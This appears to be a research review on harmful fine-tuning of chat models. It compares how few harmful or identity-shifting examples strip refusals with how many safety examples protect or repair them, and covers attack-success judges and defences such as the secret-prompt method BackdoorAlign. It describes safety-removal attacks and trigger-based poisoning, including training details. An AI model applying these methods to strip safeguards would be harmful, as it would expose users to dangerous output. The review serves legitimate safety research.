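# How many training examples it takes to remove an AI model's refusals, and how many to restore them

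## What is counted when refusals are removed, protected and restored

Developers train chat models such as ChatGPT and Llama to refuse some requests. A model asked for working malware or a fraudulent email will usually refuse or steer toward something safe. Further training can remove this behaviour. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained two such models on ten examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models then gave fully harmful answers to half or more of the test requests. The developers had used thousands of examples, perhaps far more, to teach the refusals. People often cite this contrast to argue that safety is slower to build than to break.

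Other researchers have since restored lost refusals with very small sets of examples. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) needed only a few safety examples in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, and Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) needed one in *Safety at One Shot*. These results seem to conflict with the common argument, but they may not refute it, because the numbers are counts of rather different things.

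### How a model learns to refuse

A language model's developer first adjusts billions of numerical weights until the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) well across a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which can continue text but has not been trained to refuse requests.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. In its supervised form the dataset consists of requests, each paired with the answer that the model should learn to give. Qi and colleagues write the aim of this training as

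$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\left(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta+\Delta\theta\right)$$

Here θ is the weights at the start, Δθ is the change training makes to them, and m is the number of examples. In each example, s is a standing instruction to the model, u is the user's request and a is the answer to imitate. The sum is the loss, which falls as the model gives the listed answers a higher probability. Training lowers the loss through gradient steps. In each step, the software takes a batch of examples, computes which shift of the weights would reduce the loss on that batch, and shifts them a little in that direction. An epoch is one pass through the whole dataset.

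The formula has no term for harm, so it treats a harmful request paired with a refusal or another safe reply (a safety example) the same way as that request paired with compliance (a harmful example). How much an example changes the model depends on how far the model already is from the listed answer. If the model gives the next token of that answer a probability of 0.99, the token adds about 0.01 to the loss and there is almost nothing to correct. At a probability of 0.01, the token adds about 4.6, and the push on the model's score for that token is about a hundred times stronger. Ten refusals therefore do very little to a model that already refuses, while ten compliant answers can change it a great deal. The reverse is true for a model that has lost its refusals.

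Developers usually do more than train a model to imitate example answers. Meta's report *Llama 2* (2023) describes how the company trained Llama 2-Chat, which the ten-example experiment used along with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Annotators wrote requests meant to provoke bad answers and paired them with safe answers. After a few thousand of these demonstrations, Meta switched to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compared several answers to the same request and picked the safest. Meta trained a second model to predict their choices, then trained the chat model to produce answers that the second model scored highly. To test the effect of more safety data, Meta kept about 900,000 helpfulness samples fixed and increased the safety samples in stages to about 100,000. Scores on risky requests improved, but the model also refused harmless requests more often, which is called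 over-refusal.

Recent open recipes are similar in size. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) follows the recipe published for the Olmo 3 models, with 2.1 million supervised examples and 150,000 pairs of better and worse answers. A safety dataset called CoCoNot supplies 10,957 of the examples and 2,203 of the pairs. Some companies have also changed the behaviour they train for. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training, used for GPT-5, that rewards the most helpful answer that is still safe and penalises unsafe content according to its severity, so a flat refusal is often no longer the target.

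Even the number of examples a developer uses to train refusals is therefore hard to state as a single figure. For Llama 2-Chat, it is a few thousand if only demonstrations count, but it could be far larger with the comparisons used for RLHF included.

### Where the word "asymmetry" comes from

Qi and colleagues used the word "asymmetry" twice. Their introduction mentions a "large asymmetry in investment" between the thousands or millions of data points used for safety tuning and the at most 100 harmful examples used in their attack. Later, after noting how short the attack on Llama 2-Chat had been, they wrote of an "unsettling asymmetry" between what adversaries can do and how well current alignment methods work. Both phrases compare an attacker's effort with the developer's original effort, not with the effort of restoring refusals. They also suggested only that the safety training of the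 time makes fairly superficial changes to a model, which leaves open whether a different kind of training would hold up better.

Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a brief by several of the same researchers, gave policymakers a shorter version of the result, reporting that ten harmful data points made both models respond to most harmful prompts. Guo and colleagues have since used "asymmetric" in a different sense. They use "asymmetric fragility" for their finding that harmless fine-tuning can destroy a model's refusals while its general ability declines only mildly. This compares two abilities of one model and does not count safety examples.

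### Four tasks that start from different models

Much of the confusion comes from treating four tasks as one.

*First safety training* teaches a model to refuse when it has had no earlier safety training. Meta did this for Llama 2-Chat. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues did it on a much smaller scale with base models in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), adding 100 to 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 ordinary instructions.

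*Removal* starts with an aligned model, one that already refuses harmful requests, and ends with a model that complies with them, whether or not anyone intended that result. It includes both the ten-example attack and the collapse in refusals that Guo and colleagues saw after training on 100 benign examples, which pair harmless requests with ordinary helpful answers.

*Protection* also starts from an aligned model. Someone fine-tuning the model for another purpose adds safety examples to preserve its refusals. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat on school mathematics and mixed 2,483 safety examples into the training data.

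*Repair* starts from a model that used to refuse and has stopped. The one-example result of Zhang and colleagues belongs here.

The usual contrast, ten examples against thousands, compares removing refusals with the original safety training. Comparing removal with repair is fairer, because both change the behaviour of a model that has already had safety training. That training may have left something in the weights that a single further example can bring back into use, which would explain why repair can take so few. Protection is a different case, because the safety examples have to counteract the other data in the training set, and the number needed should depend on how much of that data there is.

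### Examples, shares, passes and steps

The amount of training depends on the number of epochs and the batch size as well as the number of examples. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2-Chat on their ten examples for 5 epochs in batches of 10. Each epoch was a single batch, so removing the refusals took 5 gradient steps and 50 passes over individual examples. Zhang and colleagues trained on their one safety example for 10 epochs, which makes 10 steps and 10 passes.

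The repair needed a tenth as many distinct examples as the removal and a fifth as many passes, but twice as many gradient steps. The steps also differ in size because the learning rate scales each one, and Lyu and colleagues used a rate five times that of Zhang and colleagues.

Both figures are also amounts that were enough, and neither has been shown to be the minimum. Ten was the smallest harmful set that Qi and colleagues tried. OpenAI's fine-tuning service requires at least ten examples, so Zhang and colleagues had to use ten instead of one when they repaired GPT-4.1. The single example was selected from 256 candidates, so a person repeating the method from scratch would need more than one safety example available.

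Shares of a training set raise a different problem. Bianchi and colleagues report that 3% of safety examples, a few hundred, made a base model substantially safer. In their set-up that corresponds to about 600 examples added to 20,000 others:

$$\frac{600}{20{,}600} \approx 2.9\%$$

The researchers tested 500 and 1,000, which lie on either side. With 4 epochs in batches of 128, training takes about 640 gradient steps, and an average batch holds fewer than four safety examples. They checked every 50 steps and kept the version with the lowest loss on held-out data, so the model they tested may have had fewer steps. There were 60 times as many safety examples as there were examples in the five-step removal, and up to nearly 130 times as many steps. But most of the data in those steps was ordinary instruction data, because the base model was learning to answer questions at all while it learned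 to refuse.

Epochs can make a share misleading even within one run. The training part of GSM8K, the set of maths problems that Lyu and colleagues used, has 7,473 problems. They went through it six times and through the 2,483 safety examples once. As a share of distinct examples, the safety data made up

$$\frac{2{,}483}{2{,}483+7{,}473} \approx 25\%$$

and as a share of what the model actually processed,

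$$\frac{2{,}483}{2{,}483+6\times 7{,}473} \approx 5\%.$$

One can describe the same experiment as protection with a quarter of safety data or with a twentieth, and both descriptions are correct.

| Task and study | Starting model | Examples counted | Share of distinct examples | Passes over them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First safety training, Bianchi and colleagues | Base LLaMA | about 600 safety | 2.9% | about 2,400 |
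| Removal, Qi and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat | 10 harmful | 100% | 50 |
| Protection, Lyu and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat | 2,483 safety | 25% | 2,483 |
| Repair, Zhang and colleagues | Aligned models after harmful or task fine-tuning | 1 safety | 100% | 10 |

### How studies decide that a model has complied

Measuring the outcome takes as much care as counting the examples. Most studies report an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests on a fixed list that the model fails to refuse or answers with a harmful reply. A judge, usually a program, decides this for each answer.

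The simplest judge is a keyword match, which counts any answer without a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a success for the attacker. It is easy to run but makes predictable mistakes. Qi and colleagues describe a model that was asked for a post luring gamblers into risky bets and instead wrote one about responsible gambling, which the keyword match counted as harmful. Safe answers of the kind that OpenAI now trains for could be miscounted in the same way. A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text, and it tends to miss whatever those examples did not cover. A model judge is a general chat model given a written rubric. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 (declines) to 5 (fully carries out the request), and their headline rate counts only the 5s.

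The measured rate of harmful answers depends heavily on the judge. Qi and colleagues ran several judges over the same answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo after the ten-example attack. Perspective, a classifier for toxic language, flagged 1.5% of them, OpenAI's moderation service 10.3%, the keyword match 77.0% and GPT-4 88.8%. The low figures are clearly wrong here, because instructions for a crime can be polite. GPT-4's scores agreed well with human raters' scores when a cutoff of 3 was used to sort answers into harmful and harmless (a kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and less well on the exact score (0.54). The published rates, however, use a cutoff of 5.

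Better judges disagree less, but they still disagree. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight judges to the same 520 Llama 3 answers under one attack. The success rate was 1.9% according to a classifier from the HarmBench benchmark, 7.7% according to OpenAI's moderation service, and 5.0% according to a human annotator. The HarmBench classifier had mostly missed fake news and fake reviews, while the moderation service had flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. The result also depended on the cutoff. On a single set of 1-to-5 scores, counting everything from 3 upward gave 4.6%, and counting only the 5s gave 1.3%. Of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 39 used classifiers, 35 model judges, 14 keyword matches and 13 human annotators, often in combination, and 23 did not define harm.

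One might hope to correct for a judge's known accuracy. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explain why overall accuracy is not enough. If α is the true success rate, the rate one should expect to read off is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example two models both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. Yet one model reads as 46% and the other as 60%. Working backwards, the judge catches 76% of successes and miscounts 16% of failures for the first model, against 90% and 30% for the second. Chouldechova and colleagues were writing about hostile prompts, but the arithmetic applies to any judged rate, including one taken before and after fine-tuning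 if the training changes the style of the answers.

The measured rate also depends on the list of requests. Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat on mathematics alone, then tested it on two lists using the same judge. The success rate was 0.26% on AdvBench, a widely used list, and 11.00% on DirectHarm4, which they assembled from categories where fine-tuned models tend to fail. There is also no fixed conversion between lists. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), Olmo 3's rate of unsafe answers fell tenfold from the base model to the finished Instruct version on one benchmark, from 39.0% to 3.9%, but less than fourfold on another, from 35.4% to 9.8%.

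The studies in the table above measure harmfulness in different ways. Qi and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues both count the responses that get GPT-4's top score for harmfulness, but they use different lists of prompts. Zhang and colleagues use the HarmBench classifier to calculate their attack success rate, and Bianchi and colleagues use a trained model that predicts a degree of harmfulness. A jump from near zero to a large majority within one study is safe to believe, because all eight judges in the experiment by Wan and colleagues scored a strong attack at least 58 percentage points above a weak one. A difference of five points between two studies may be due entirely to their different judges.

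A low attack success rate can also come from a model that refuses everything. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) trained five models on refusals alone. The models reached their maximum refusal rate on harmful requests within a few steps, but three of them were also refusing more than 80% of harmless requests by step 10, and the other two by step 30. Mixing in ordinary helpful answers, in proportions that differed from model to model, restored some of their ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The one-example repair also lasts ten steps, so a count of safety examples can be taken as a measure of restored behaviour only if an over-refusal rate is reported with it.

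## Experiments that mix harmful and safety examples in one training set

The counts for removal and repair come from separate runs, which differ in learning rate, number of steps and other settings. Putting harmful and safety examples into one training set removes most of these differences. The model trains on both kinds from the same starting weights and for the same number of epochs, and the same judge scores the result. If a harmful example affects a model more than a safety example does, the difference should appear when the set contains equal numbers of each.

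### Harmful examples on their own

The baseline is training on harmful examples alone. Qi and colleagues trained models on 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples for 5 epochs, then tested them on 330 requests from 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. The table gives the share of fully harmful answers, meaning those that GPT-4 gave its top score for harmfulness.

| Harmful examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2-Chat (7B) |
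|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 88.8% | 50.0% |
| 50 | 87.0% | 80.3% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 80.0% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo lost nearly all of its refusals after training on ten examples, and another ninety added three percentage points to the loss. Llama 2-Chat lost its refusals somewhat more slowly, levelling off by 50 examples. Part of its further loss between ten and fifty examples may come from longer training, since it took 5 gradient steps with ten examples and 25 with fifty.

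Later open models are no more resistant to harmful fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues trained three of them on 100 harmful examples. The attack success rate, measured by the HarmBench classifier, rose from 1.5% to 95.5% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 23.6% to 98.5% for Mistral 7B and from 12.1% to 98.8% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

Because the effect of harmful examples levels off early, most of the mixing experiments test safety examples against far more harmful examples than removing refusals requires. They use 100, about ten times the number needed for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

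### Adding safety examples to the mixture

Qi and colleagues added safety examples from the set that Bianchi and colleagues had released to their 100 harmful examples, and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on the result. They did the same with ten "identity-shifting" examples, which contain no harmful request and instead train the model to take on an obedient persona. (A third mixture used harmless instruction data, where safety examples helped less.)

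| Other data in the set | Safety examples added | Fully harmful answers | Average score (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful | 0 | 91.8% | 4.82 |
| 100 harmful | 10 | 72.1% | 4.03 |
| 100 harmful | 50 | 26.4% | 2.11 |
| 100 harmful | 100 | 23.0% | 2.00 |
| 10 identity-changing | 0 | 87.3% | 4.67 |
| 10 identity-changing | 3 | 43.3% | 3.00 |
| 10 identity-changing | 5 | 40.0% | 3.06 |
| 10 identity-changing | 10 | 13.0% | 1.58 |

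In these runs, safety examples outweighed an equal number of harmful or identity-changing examples on most requests. With 100 harmful and 100 safety examples, the model gave a fully harmful answer to 76 of the 330 requests, compared with 303 without the safety examples. With ten identity-changing and ten safety examples, it did so for 43, compared with 288 without the safety examples. Half as many safety examples as harmful ones were enough to prevent most of the damage.

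The model still gave more fully harmful answers than it had before the training, when it gave them to 6 of the 330 requests in the first set-up and none in the second. Qi and colleagues expected this because RLHF had produced the original refusals, while the added data only gave the model refusals to imitate. Their experiment does not test that explanation. Another possible explanation is that the model was still being trained on the harmful examples.

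The average scores show what the partial protection looks like. With 100 examples of each kind, the 23.0% of answers that scored 5 account for 1.15 of the average of 2.00, which leaves

$$\frac{2.00-0.23\times 5}{0.77}\approx 1.1$$

as the average of all the others. The lowest possible score is 1, so nearly all the others were clean refusals or similarly safe. The model had not become mildly harmful across the board. It refused some requests outright and fully carried out others.

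Small differences between rows are weak evidence. Going from 50 to 100 safety examples changed the outcome on 11 requests. In the identity experiment, going from 3 to 5 lowered the rate slightly but raised the average score.

### How many safety examples offset a harmful one

The number of safety examples needed depends on how much of the lost safety one wants to restore. To halve the rate of fully harmful answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo needed about 3 safety examples for every 10 other training examples. With the identity-changing data, that ratio cut the measured rate from 87.3% to 43.3%. With the 100 harmful examples, halving the rate would take about 33 safety examples, estimated by linear interpolation between the results at 10 and 50.

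Restoring nearly all of the protection takes far more safety examples. In *BackdoorAlign*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2-Chat on the same kind of 100-example harmful set with different numbers of ordinary safety examples. They judged the answers by keyword match, so their rates are not comparable with the GPT-4 scores above. The rate was 3.3% before the attack and 94.9% after it. Adding 11 safety examples lowered it to 34.9%, 100 to 33.1%, 200 to 9.8% and 300 to 4.7%. Getting close to the original level took about three safety examples per harmful one, roughly ten times the ratio that halved the rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

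A few safety examples among many harmful ones had little effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo but a large effect on Llama 2-Chat. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, ten lowered the rate by 20 points in the experiment by Qi and colleagues, and 11 lowered it from 75.6% to 60.0% in the one by Wang and colleagues. On Llama 2-Chat, 11 lowered it by 60 points. Wang and colleagues had used Llama 2-Chat to write the safe answers for both models, so Llama 2-Chat was relearning its own phrasing while GPT-3.5 Turbo was imitating another model's. That may explain some of the gap, but they did not test it.

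Harmless data counteracts harmful examples much less reliably than safety data does. When Wang and colleagues mixed the 100 harmful examples with 1,000 examples of an ordinary task, the attack still succeeded on 72.0% of requests when the task was dialogue summaries and 55.6% when it was database queries. In a similar test on Llama 3.1 8B, Zhang and colleagues found success rates between 93.6% and 99.1%, depending on the task. Ordinary examples do not show the model how to answer a harmful request, so they counteract the harmful ones only indirectly.

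### What the aligned starting point contributes

All of these models had been through safety training before the mixed run. This could give the safety examples an unfair advantage, because they only have to preserve an existing behaviour, while the harmful examples have to replace it. Safety examples hardly affect a model that still refuses, but they start to counteract the harmful examples as those weaken its refusals.

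A simple calculation suggests that refusals had some advantage. Suppose the model cannot tell the requests in the h harmful examples from those in the s safety examples, and let q be the probability it gives to complying. The loss from that choice is

$$-h\log q - s\log(1-q),$$

which is lowest at

$$q=\frac{h}{h+s}.$$

In a mix of 100 harmful and 50 safety examples, two thirds of the examples are harmful. A model that fitted this mix and had no other tendency to comply or refuse would comply more often than it refused. But after training on this mix, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave fully harmful answers to only 26.4% of requests.

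The earlier safety training could explain the difference, but so could the test method. Qi and colleagues had the model pick the most likely token at every step. Refusals tend to start with the same few words, while compliant answers start in many different ways, so a refusal's first word can be the most likely one even when the model is more likely to comply overall. If that happened here, the same model would look less safe under the more random sampling that many chat services use.

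Training a base model on the mixture removes earlier safety training as a factor. Ham, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough*, did this with Llama 3 8B. They simulated a customer who uploads 1,000 examples, of which 0, 100, 300 or 500 are harmful and the rest are school mathematics. The provider's own alignment data combines refusals of harmful requests with helpful answers to harmless ones. They compared the usual arrangement, in which the provider trains on its own data and then on the customer's, with a single run on both datasets that starts from the base model. A classifier judged 1,000 answers to held-out requests.

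| Alignment data | 0 harmful | 100 harmful | 300 harmful | 500 harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 examples, beforehand | 4.9% | 48.1% | 78.2% | 79.8% |
| 10,000 examples, beforehand | 2.2% | 16.2% | 57.3% | 71.3% |
| 1,000 examples, in the same run | 0.9% | 2.0% | 4.3% | 15.7% |

The mixed run did well even though the model had not been aligned beforehand. With 500 harmful examples and 1,000 alignment examples in the training set, the harmful rate was 15.7%, and it was 7.3% in the study's main comparison of methods. The full set of 10,000 alignment examples is half refusals and half helpful answers. If the smaller set has the same proportions, it holds about 500 refusals, and this would be another case where refusals mostly offset an equal number of harmful examples.

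Timing mattered more than quantity: a thousand alignment examples in the same run as the harmful ones protected the model much better than ten thousand given beforehand. In the popular contrast between ten harmful examples and thousands of safety examples, all the safety examples came earlier, and the later run included none. Some of the apparent strength of harmful data may therefore be the ordinary advantage of whatever a model learned last. However, Ham and colleagues did their own safety training, on at most 10,000 examples. A commercial developer's longer training with RLHF might resist later data better, although the ten-example attack on Llama 2-Chat gives little reason to count on it.

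Starting from an aligned model seems to add only modest resistance if no fresh safety data is included. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, a survey first posted in 2024, includes its own test of fine-tuning on film reviews mixed with rising shares of harmful data. The aligned model resisted slightly better than a model without safety training, until the harmful share was high enough to overwhelm both. Ham and colleagues also tested a method that adds safety examples while fine-tuning an already aligned model. With 500 harmful examples, it ended at 53.7%, well above the mixed run from the base model. The comparison is loose because the two methods may not have received the same amount of safety data, but it doesn't suggest that starting from an aligned model was the deciding factor.

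Ham and colleagues also varied the size of the customer's dataset while keeping a tenth of it harmful. When alignment training came only before training on the customer's data, the harmful rate rose from 16.2% at 1,000 examples to 38.7% at 1,500, 55.7% at 2,000 and 63.2% at 2,500. Because the share of harmful data was constant, the increase must have come from the growing number of harmful examples or the longer training that came with it. When the base model was trained on alignment and customer data together, the alignment data grew along with the customer's, and the rate stayed between 1.0% and 1.7%. A fixed amount of earlier safety training becomes less effective as harmful examples accumulate, but increasing the safety data in proportion can hold the rate steady.

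In the mixed run, the customer's data and the alignment data still sometimes push the model's weights in opposing directions. Ham and colleagues found this conflict in 35% of the gradients with no harmful examples and in 46% with 500. When a provider can find the harmful examples, removing them works better than adding safety examples to counter them. Filtering the data before ordinary fine-tuning reduced the 71.3% in the table to 1.5%. However, Ham and colleagues had trained that filter on data from the same source as the harmful examples, and a filter would have more trouble with something like the identity-changing set.

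These results cover a narrow range of models. Ham and colleagues repeated their main comparison on Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2 7B, with 100 harmful examples, and the mixed run again stayed below 2%. Those two models and the one in the main comparison are all small models from 2024. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) trained the larger GPT-4o on a mix of wrong and correct answers, and safety dropped sharply once 10% of the training data was wrong. Correct answers are not refusals, so this result does not show how many safety examples would offset a given number of harmful ones, but it does show that a model can become less safe even when a large majority of its training data is good.

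### Eleven safety examples and a secret prompt

Three hundred safety examples for every hundred harmful ones is a lot to add to a customer's data. Wang and colleagues' method, BackdoorAlign, reached about the same level of protection with 11 safety examples by adapting a backdoor attack. In such an attack, someone plants training examples that share an unusual marker, and the model learns to behave differently whenever the marker appears. BackdoorAlign uses the marker to trigger refusals. A small number of examples can be enough because the marker makes them easy to tell apart from the rest of the data.

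The provider of a fine-tuning service first generates a secret prompt of 150 random tokens. It then takes 11 safety examples, one for each category of prohibited request, and puts the secret prompt in front of the standing instruction in each of them. The customer's examples stay as they are. Training runs on both sets together. If k is the secret prompt, examples 1 to N come from the customer and examples N + 1 to M are the provider's, the training minimises

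$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}-\log p_\theta(a_i\mid s_i,u_i)\;+\sum_{i=N+1}^{M}-\log p_\theta(a_i\mid k\,\|\,s_i,u_i),$$

where ‖ means that one text follows directly after the other. The two sums no longer contradict each other. The model can fit the first by complying when k is absent and the second by refusing when k is present. Once the model is in service, the provider silently places k in front of every conversation, so that customers always meet the version that refuses.

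| Training data | Llama 2-Chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 3.3% | 5.5% |
| 100 harmful | 94.9% | 75.6% |
| 100 harmful, 11 plain safety | 34.9% | 60.0% |
| 100 harmful, 11 safety with secret prompt | 3.6% | 14.9% |

Wang and colleagues checked that the refusals came from the learned link with the secret prompt. When they left the prompt out at the time of use, Llama 2-Chat's attack success rate went back up to 26.2%. When they added it to requests to a model trained on plain safety examples, the rate fell only from 34.9% to 33.1%. The method leaves most of the harmful behaviour in the weights and ties the refusals to a condition that the provider controls, so the 11 examples are a poor measure of how much safety data it takes to undo harmful training in general.

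The choice of examples also matters. The 3.6% result came from using one example per category, but the test used the same categories. Randomly chosen examples gave 7.6%, and examples written by a language model gave 20.7%. Replacing the random tokens with a meaningful instruction of similar length raised the rate to just over 7%.

Wang and colleagues suggest that so few examples suffice because the original model already refuses harmful requests and only has to learn to associate the secret prompt with doing so. This would also explain why the prompt does not make the model refuse harmless requests, which it had no habit of refusing. They did not try the method on a base model. Starting from an aligned model probably matters more here than in the mixed run by Ham and colleagues, which had enough alignment data to teach refusal from scratch.

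The provider has to control both the training and every later use of the model. It must also keep the prompt secret, because a customer who guessed it could include it in harmful examples and train the refusals away. The method therefore suits a company that fine-tunes and runs models on its own servers, but it doesn't protect a model whose weights people can download, since they can leave the prompt out. The extra training took only about two seconds per epoch in the Llama 2-Chat experiment, but the prompt adds 150 tokens to every later conversation.

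BackdoorAlign may also make models less capable. Wang and colleagues found little loss, but Zhang and colleagues, who were proposing a rival method, found more when they applied BackdoorAlign to models fine-tuned on harmless database queries. Llama 2-Chat's attack success rate fell from 15.4% to 6.9%, but its score on the database task also fell, from 99.4 to 91.5, as did its accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 45.8% to 43.2%. GPT-4.1's task score fell less, from 100.0 to 98.4, and its MMLU accuracy fell by about two points.

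An attacker can use the same kind of conditional learning. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), an attack's success depended mainly on the number of harmful examples with a hidden trigger, even when the training set included an equal number of refusals and the other data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. A model can also learn such a condition without anyone planting it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, after training on insecure code mixed with good examples, still gave misaligned answers when its standing instruction concerned coding, and did so more often as the share of insecure code rose. A low rate of harmful answers after mixed training may therefore hold only for requests similar to those tested.

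## Experiments that add a few percent of refusals to harmless training data

Most people who fine-tune a model use data with no harmful examples, such as maths problems or customer questions, but the training can still weaken the model's refusals. A common remedy is to add a few percent of safety examples. That figure comes from Bianchi and colleagues, whose models did not refuse to begin with. In later experiments on aligned models, the result depended less on the number of safety examples than on their content.

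### Where the figure comes from

Bianchi and colleagues mixed 100 to 2,000 safety examples into 20,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a public set of requests with helpful answers. They trained the base models LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B on each mixture. The safety examples began as questions from a set that Anthropic had collected by paying people to provoke bad answers. The researchers used GPT-3.5 Turbo to turn these questions into instructions and write safe replies, most of which were refusals.

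With no safety examples in its training data, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. Adding 100 safety examples (0.5% of the data) lowered its average harmfulness score, and adding 500 to 1,000 (2.4% to 4.8%) lowered it substantially. General ability hardly changed. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, the model scored 77.2 without safety examples and 77.1 with 2,000.

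Bianchi and colleagues mainly measured harmfulness as an average score from 0 to 4, which cannot be converted into a share of requests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) nevertheless cites them for the claim that adding about 5% refusals to the training data is often enough to get safe answers to about 95% of harmful requests.

Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) report such a share in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*. They added examples from the same safety set to 20,000 Alpaca instructions, trained Llama 2 7B on the mixture, and tested the model on SALAD-Bench, a large collection of harmful requests.

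| Safety examples | Share of mixture | Attack success rate, random examples | Attack success rate, chosen examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | about 58% | – |
| 50 | 0.2% | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 38.7% | 31.4% |
| 150 | 0.7% | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 2.4% | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 7.1% | 6.3% |

With random examples, about 1% of the mixture prevented three quarters of the harmful answers. Beyond 500 examples there was little left to gain.

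This experiment and the original one both seem to measure the effect of teaching a model to refuse for the first time, although Pham and colleagues present their work as a way to stop models forgetting their refusals. The name Llama 2 7B refers to the base model, not the chat version, and the model's harmfulness scores were close to those of the base version of Llama 3. Neither experiment shows how many examples an aligned model needs to keep its refusals, or how many it would take to restore them.

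Even the zero in such a table can be misleading, because ordinary training data sometimes contains refusals. Bianchi and colleagues also tested Guanaco, a model trained on a public set of conversations called Open Assistant. Guanaco gave 24 unsafe answers out of 50, compared with 44 for Alpaca, and they concluded that Open Assistant must include some safety data.

### The same examples on an aligned model

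Qi and colleagues took GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI had already trained to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuned it for one epoch on Alpaca plus different numbers of Bianchi and colleagues' safety examples. Before this fine-tuning, the model gave fully harmful answers to 5.5% of the 330 test requests.

| Safety examples added to Alpaca | Fully harmful answers | Average score (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
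| 0 | 31.8% | 2.47 |
| 250 | 21.8% | 2.00 |
| 500 | 19.7% | 1.89 |
| 1,000 | 22.1% | 1.99 |

Training on Alpaca alone raised the number of requests the model answered harmfully by 87, from 18 to 105. Adding 250 safety examples prevented 33 of those 87 harmful answers, and adding 1,000 instead prevented 32. The last three rows differ too little to rank, but they give no sign that more safety examples of this kind would have brought the number back to the original 18.

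The safety examples may have been too small a part of the training. The full Alpaca dataset has about 52,000 instructions, so if Qi and colleagues used all of it, 1,000 safety examples made up about 2% of the training data. They also trained for one epoch, whereas Bianchi and colleagues trained for up to four. But if a shortage of safety data were the whole problem, the rate should have kept falling between 250 and 1,000 safety examples.

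Gaps in what the safety examples covered would explain the plateau better. Qi and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning did the most damage in a few categories of request, including malware, fraud and political campaigning. If the safety set had few examples on those subjects, adding more of it would not have helped much. The rate also levelled off near the 23.0% that remained when 100 safety examples were mixed with 100 harmful ones, as it would if the model failed to refuse the same requests both times. Qi and colleagues did not test this explanation. An unfamiliar style of refusal is a less likely cause, because GPT-3.5 Turbo had written the safe replies itself.

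Despite the plateau, safety examples don't always work worse on aligned models. Pham and colleagues added 50 or 100 random safety examples to the Alpaca instructions and compared the base and aligned versions of Llama 3. On the same scale from 0 to 4, going from 50 to 100 examples lowered the base model's harmfulness from 2.09 to 1.80 and the aligned model's from 1.28 to 0.83. Some of the gap between the two models may come from refusals that the aligned one would have kept anyway. But the second 50 examples also lowered the aligned model's score by more, as one would expect if they were reviving a behaviour it had already learned.

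### Requests that look different from the safety examples

Safety data can be less effective against harmful requests whose grammar differs from that of the training examples. Bianchi and colleagues trained some models on harmful questions and others on the same questions reworded as instructions. The models trained only on questions complied with harmful instructions more often, although the subject matter was the same.

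Lyu and colleagues found a larger gap when they added all 2,483 safety examples to Llama 2-Chat's maths training. Most of the harmful requests in that set are direct, single-sentence requests, like those in DirectHarm4 and AdvBench. Adding the safety examples reduced the success rate on DirectHarm4 after maths training from 11.00% to 0.25%, or from 46.42% to 1.25% with different standard wording around each request.

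They then had GPT-4 write 100 requests that start like a school maths problem and end with a harmful request. The original model gave harmful answers to at most 4. After training on maths, it gave harmful answers to between 22 and 41, depending on the standard wording used. Adding the safety examples to the training data reduced this to between 12 and 14. Each figure comes from a single run, and all 100 requests lead up to the same kind of harmful social media post. Still, the results differ greatly from those on DirectHarm4, even though the model was trained on the same number of safety examples in both cases.

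Changing when the safety prompt was used worked better on the disguised requests than adding safety examples. A safety prompt is a standing instruction to answer safely, which developers often put in front of every conversation. Lyu and colleagues left it out during fine-tuning and added it only when the model was in use. The model gave harmful answers to 5 of the 100 requests when the training data had no safety examples, and to 4 when it had all 2,483. With the safety prompt in both training and use, the model gave 38 and 12 harmful answers, respectively. Much of the damage in this experiment was evidently tied to the format of the training data, and the model still refused when the format changed.

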